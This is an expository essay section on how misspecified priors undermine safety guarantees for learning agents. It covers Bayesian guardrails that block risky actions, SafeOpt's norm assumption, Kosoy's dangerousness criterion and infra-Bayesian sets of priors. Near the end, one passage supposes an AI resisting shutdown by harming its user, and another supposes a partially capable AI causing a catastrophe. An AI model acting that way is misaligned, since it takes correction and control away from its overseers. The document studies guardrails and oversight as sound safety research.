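Another way to protect against a poor prior is to check each proposed action separately. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that estimates the risk of an action and blocks it if the risk is too high. The agent proposing the actions can be of any kind.

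They compare the guardrail to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority may overrule the one member who correctly predicts harm. If it always adopts the most alarming prediction, it can't underestimate the risk, but some member will object to almost anything. The guardrail therefore uses only sufficiently plausible theories.

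The agent chooses which theories to keep by the asking imitator's rule, so a lower α lets it keep less probable ones. If α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of *every* action the agent ever considers is at most the highest risk that any kept theory assigns to that action. This holds even if the data come from a changing situation and the agent's choices influence them.

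If w is one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below one in 100 million. A theory with a posterior probability of one in 50 million could then block an action. If w is zero, no positive α is small enough.

A simpler bound doesn't need the list of kept theories. It is the largest product of any theory's posterior probability and the risk that theory predicts, divided by δw. In the same example, a theory with a posterior of one in 100,000 that predicts certain harm would put this bound at 1,000, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. For independent observations from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues prove that the theory with the largest product eventually predicts at least as much risk as the true theory does. They give no figure for how much data this takes.

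The guardrails were tested in a simulated game. In each episode, an agent chooses repeatedly among 10 actions for up to 25 steps. Ten yes-or-no features describe each action, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the average reward. The agent starts with equal weight on each of the 1,024 possible lists. If the reward at any step exceeds a threshold, set at about the average reward expected from the best action, the game "explodes" and the episode ends. The most rewarding actions therefore tend to be the most dangerous.

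The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail at several limits on the risk allowed per step. Because risk accumulates, an agent would have a 93% chance of dying within 25 steps if every action carried a 10% risk, and a 22% chance if every action carried a 1% risk. With a guardrail that was given the true list, the agent almost never died at low limits but often died at 10%. With one that averaged over the posterior, the agent never died at low limits, but at higher limits it died often and generally earned less reward than with the guardrail given the true list.

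When α was close to 1, the guardrail from the theorem rarely blocked anything and deaths were frequent. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward. At values in between, it did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

Since w is 1/1,024 here, the theorem gives 99% assurance only if α is below about 0.00001, and it guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. In practice, across all actions, the guardrail overestimated risk more often than the theorem requires, even at larger values of α. With a large α, however, the overestimates came from safer actions, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 50%.

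The experiment also doesn't test a poor prior, because the researchers drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. Even with an exactly correct prior, the setting with a guarantee let the agent do very little. Bengio and colleagues list this excess caution as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from a harmless action.

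### When the prior is slightly wrong

In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) measure how much reward an agent loses when its prior is wrong. Their main example is Thompson sampling, another name for posterior sampling, here with a new draw at each step. They compare two such agents in environments drawn from a distribution P, one with P as its prior and the other with a different prior, P′.

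Let ε be the total variation distance between the priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of hypotheses. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the run lasts H steps, the agents' expected total rewards differ by at most 2H²ε. The proof has three steps:

1. At each step, the two posteriors differ by at most 2ε on average, so the agents' chances of choosing any given action differ by at most that much.
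2. Over H steps, the chance that the wrong prior changes the course of the run is therefore at most 2Hε.
3. A changed run loses at most H units of reward, which gives 2H²ε.

With ε = 0.001 and 25 steps, the wrong prior reduces reward by at most 1.25 units out of 25. With 1,000 steps, the formula gives a maximum loss of 2,000 units, but only 1,000 are available, so it guarantees nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the loss must grow with the square of H, the number of steps, up to a constant factor. In many long runs the data would correct the prior, but they are interested in short ones, such as a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a new visitor leaves.

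The proof doesn't rely on any special feature of these simple choice problems, and the result extends to environments with hidden states and lasting consequences. It also covers traps, because step 3 already allows for the loss of the whole run. But the result is an average over P. Suppose P gives one in a million to hypothesis C, in which the high pump setting bursts the main, and P′ leaves C out. Over 100 steps, leaving out C loses at most 0.02 units on average, but it may lose nearly all 100 if C is true. This is another case where average reward barely reflects the hypothesis that matters for safety, which supports Shah.

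An agent's sensitivity to its prior also depends on its rule for acting. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of an agent that always takes a certain action if its prior gives any weight to a world where that action is best. An arbitrarily small change in the prior can reverse this agent's behaviour. Thompson sampling is much more stable, because a small change in the posterior changes the chance of each action only slightly. Kosoy's algorithm and the pessimistic agent resemble the unstable agent in this respect, because they have hard thresholds for keeping a hypothesis.

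One of their simulations had 20 actions, 10 steps per episode and 16 possible tasks. Four of the tasks had a probability of 9/40 each and the other twelve had 1/120 each. The misinformed agents started with equal weights on all 16, so ε was 0.65. Four actions quickly revealed which task the agent was in but never gave high rewards. Thompson sampling never used them under either prior, because none of them was the best action in any task. A method that looks one step ahead and accounts for the value of information used them at once, even with the wrong prior. With the right prior, it did much better than every version of Thompson sampling. The rule for acting mattered a great deal here, as Kosoy's view would suggest. But the bound for this look-ahead method is 4,600 times weaker than the bound for Thompson sampling, so a more careful rule may also be more sensitive to a wrong prior.

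An agent that faces many similar tasks can learn a better prior from the early ones. In another simulation, an agent with six actions chose at random for the first 5,000 of 10,000 episodes, then performed about as well as one given the right prior. When an agent learned only the average reward of each action and ignored how the rewards vary together, its performance levelled off much lower. This approach requires random actions to be harmless, so it cannot be used to learn which actions are ruinous.

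### Safety that rests on one number

Engineers already face this problem in *safe Bayesian optimisation*, which searches for the best setting of a machine or a medical device while trying never to use a dangerous one. Each setting has an unknown score, and the search may only use settings that score above a safety threshold. The best-known method, SafeOpt, works outwards from a few settings known to be safe.

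SafeOpt's prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its *kernel* determines how closely the scores of nearby settings should agree. After each measurement, the method computes an estimate and a standard deviation for every setting, then forms a band that extends β standard deviations above and below the estimate. (This β is unrelated to the pessimistic agent's β.) A setting counts as safe if the bottom of its band is above the threshold. The safety theorem holds only if β is large enough, and the required value depends on the *norm* of the true function, a number that is larger for functions that vary more sharply than the kernel implies.

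In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation they knew of had replaced the required β with a rule of thumb, such as 2, 3 or 4. To test the effect, they generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 sets of noisy measurements for each. With β = 2, the true function left the band in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 cases. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the rule of thumb worked well for some functions and very badly for others.

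They then ran the whole search 10,000 times on one function and counted the runs that used at least one unsafe setting. Runs that used the theorem's formula for β were supposed to fail at most 1% of the time.

| How the researchers set β | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb, β = 2 | 2,862 (28.6%) |
| Theorem's formula, with the norm wrongly set to 2.5 | 1,338 (13.4%) |
| Theorem's formula, with the true norm of 10 | 0 |

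The second row is the clearest measurement of how much a poor prior reduces safety. The kernel, the data and the rule for acting were the same as in the third row, and only one number in the assumptions was wrong. Choosing a very large norm doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the band so wide that the search can't leave its starting point. Fiedler and colleagues also know of no way to work out how large the norm must be from realistic knowledge of a machine, and *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) repeats this conclusion for the knowledge engineers typically have.

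They also observe that many other kernel methods don't need this number. One can prove that such a method learns at a certain rate by assuming only that the true function belongs to the right class, whatever its norm. Within this narrow field, this is strong evidence for Shah's view, because a safe learner can use the same class of functions as a capable one and still need to know something more about the true function.

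Fiedler and colleagues propose a method that doesn't use the prior to check safety. It assumes instead that the score can't change faster than a known rate L and that measurement error is at most E. Suppose a pump's measured score at 4 bar is 1.0 above the safety threshold, with E = 0.1 and L = 0.5 per bar. The true margin is then at least 0.9, so every pressure within 1.8 bar of that setting is safe. The method still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, but a bad prior now only slows the search. In their experiments, the method was safe, and on several kinds of function it found good settings faster than the original with a valid β. They have no proof that it always explores well.

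The remedy partly supports Kosoy, because the prior is still chosen for capability and a separate rule handles safety. But that rule depends on additional knowledge, much like the similarity assumption that Plaut and colleagues make. An engineer may well know how fast a pressure can change. If not, the search can't simply estimate L from data, because it would first need measurements already known to be safe. In the experiments, the researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10%.

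Other researchers use data to choose or adjust a prior specifically so that a search will be safe. Rothfuss and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, learn a prior from earlier, related tasks and select it by how reliable its uncertainty estimates are. On benchmark functions and a high-precision motion system, their priors sped up the search while keeping it safe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm from data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting search. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) estimates the norm from how quickly an approximation's error shrinks as measurements accumulate, but assumes the measurements are noise-free and safe to take.

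### When no hypothesis is true

The true function stays in the kernel's class if only the norm is wrong, but a wrong kernel can exclude it, even one of the right type that only assumes the wrong typical distance over which scores change. The truth then has weight w = 0, so both ln(1/w) and 1/w are infinite.

When the prior excludes the true hypothesis and observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence, as Bengio and colleagues note. Suppose the pump's high setting fills the tank 60% of the time, but the program's only hypotheses are A (90%) and B (30%). B is closer to the truth, with a divergence of 0.19 nats against 0.31 for A. Starting from equal weights, the program assigns B a probability of about 99% after about 40 trials of the high setting. It then chooses the low setting, which fills the tank 50% of the time, although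 the high setting is better.

The program loses a tenth of a unit of reward per round as a result. The harm to safety can be much greater, because the closest hypothesis is the one that best predicts the usual observations. Such a hypothesis can describe ordinary days very accurately and still be completely wrong about the day when the main bursts.

If its prior excludes the true hypothesis, the Golden Handcuffs agent keeps its safety guarantee but loses the limit on how often it defers to its overseers, so it might stay safe by handing them control indefinitely.

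### Strong enough to do damage

Kosoy has worried that the true hypothesis may be missing from the prior of an AI that learns what its user wants by asking questions. If the user's beliefs are too complex for the AI to model, a regret bound that assumes realizability guarantees nothing. The AI may still find partial models that are good enough to act on, and it could then be able to cause a catastrophe without being able to know that it shouldn't. On this account, a safe design can become unsafe when someone builds a weaker version of it. This is a problem for the argument that a capable agent can easily model its overseer, because that argument doesn't cover an agent that is capable in some ways but poor at modelling people.

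Kosoy therefore proposed a second criterion, *dangerousness*, to apply alongside the regret bound. It compares the AI with a baseline policy that is known to be fairly safe, such as doing nothing or always using the low setting. In the first scenario, the baseline policy runs until some event S that the AI could observe. In the second, the AI runs until S. In both, the policy that is best by the user's beliefs then takes over. The AI's dangerousness with respect to S is the expected utility of the first scenario minus that of the second. It should be close to zero or negative for every S, in every world that meets a few basic assumptions, for example that most questions are fairly harmless and that the user's beliefs don't change too fast.

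The event S is meant to catch damage that shows up only later. Suppose a program disables the pump's high setting and then always uses the low one. Over 1,000 rounds it earns 500 on average, the same as the baseline. Now let S be that an engineer arrives after 100 rounds who can use the high setting to fill the tank 90% of the time. If the baseline ran for those 100 rounds, the expected total is 50 + 810 = 860. If the program ran instead, the engineer has only the low setting left, and the expected total is 50 + 450 = 500. The program's dangerousness is the difference, 360.

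Kosoy thinks an AI might meet this criterion without a good prior. One can treat the user's beliefs as a list of answers to possible questions. If the AI draws questions at random from a fixed distribution and checks its predictions against the user's answers, it learns how reliable its predictions are, whatever its prior. After 300 correct predictions in a row, for example, it can be 95% confident that its error rate on such questions is below 1%. If the AI took only actions that this tested knowledge shows to be safe, and otherwise followed the baseline, a poor prior would make it less useful but not more dangerous.

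An AI that met the criterion would also accept being shut down, if shutting down is the baseline and the user's stated beliefs support it. Resisting by irreversibly harming the user would lose a great deal of value, and so would harmless resistance that went on for long. Kosoy suggests that developers could even use a learning algorithm nobody understands, as long as it attached a formal proof of safety to each action and a simple program checked the proofs.

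An error rate below 1% on random questions is weak evidence of accuracy on the one rare question on which a catastrophe depends. Kosoy raises a different doubt, about people who change their minds. The AI may become certain that the operator would approve the high setting if asked. But in the worst case, it can't become certain that no argument would make the operator withdraw that approval, because it would have to rule out every possible argument, such as one that someone might make by pointing out a crack in the main. Kosoy concedes that the criterion appears infeasible if the AI needs a debate between opposing arguments to find out what people really think.

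### Sets of priors

The criterion lets a safe agent do without a true hypothesis by falling back on a baseline. Another option is to make hypotheses less specific, so that one of them is more likely to be true. In *infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy developed with Appel, a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over what will happen, and the agent judges each policy by the worst distribution in the set.

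For the pump, hypothesis A′ could be that the high setting fills the tank at least 55% of the time, and B′ that it does so at most 45% of the time. The true frequency, 60%, contradicts A and B but agrees with A′. A program that accepts A′ will use the high setting, because 55% is better than the 50% it gets from the low one. The frequency may drift from day to day, as long as it stays above 55%. But a theorem for such an agent guarantees only about as much reward as A′ implies, which is 55 units per 100 rounds instead of 60.

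*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies regret for agents with hypotheses of this kind. In one class, each hypothesis has one recommended action for each state. It predicts only that, after this action, the reward plus a score for the next state will be at least a certain amount on average, and it makes no prediction about any other action. An agent that judges actions by the worst case will therefore avoid the others, much as the pessimistic agent avoids new events. Such an agent also has to find its policy in a reasonable time, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies that problem for repeated choices in which the state does not change.

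A single prior can sometimes do the same job as a set of priors. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a designer could keep rewards between 0 and 1 but have the agent assign a reward of −L to the outcome in which its observations stop. If an action is otherwise worth 0.9 but has a 1% chance of ending the observations, then with L = 1,000 the agent values it at about −9. This amounts to assuming the worst about whatever the prior doesn't cover, so using a set of priors isn't sharply distinct from using one prior with a cautious rule.

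Capability alone gives a designer some reason to use sets. The world is far more complicated than any agent in it, so an agent that needs a complete and exactly true hypothesis will rarely have one. The program that settled on B lost reward for this reason. This is the best case for Kosoy's view here, since the same theory of incomplete hypotheses would serve both safety and capability. But capability is a fairly weak reason to use sets when mistakes are small. The program with A and B still earned 50 of a possible 60 units per 100 rounds, and its designer could fix the problem by adding another precise hypothesis.

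Reward and safety also call for different sets. A designer who wants reward will make each set as narrow as the data allow, because a narrower set guarantees more. A′ guarantees 55% and so rules out a burst main, as A did. A safe agent also needs a hypothesis that leaves open what the high setting will do, and that hypothesis guarantees nothing if the agent uses that setting.
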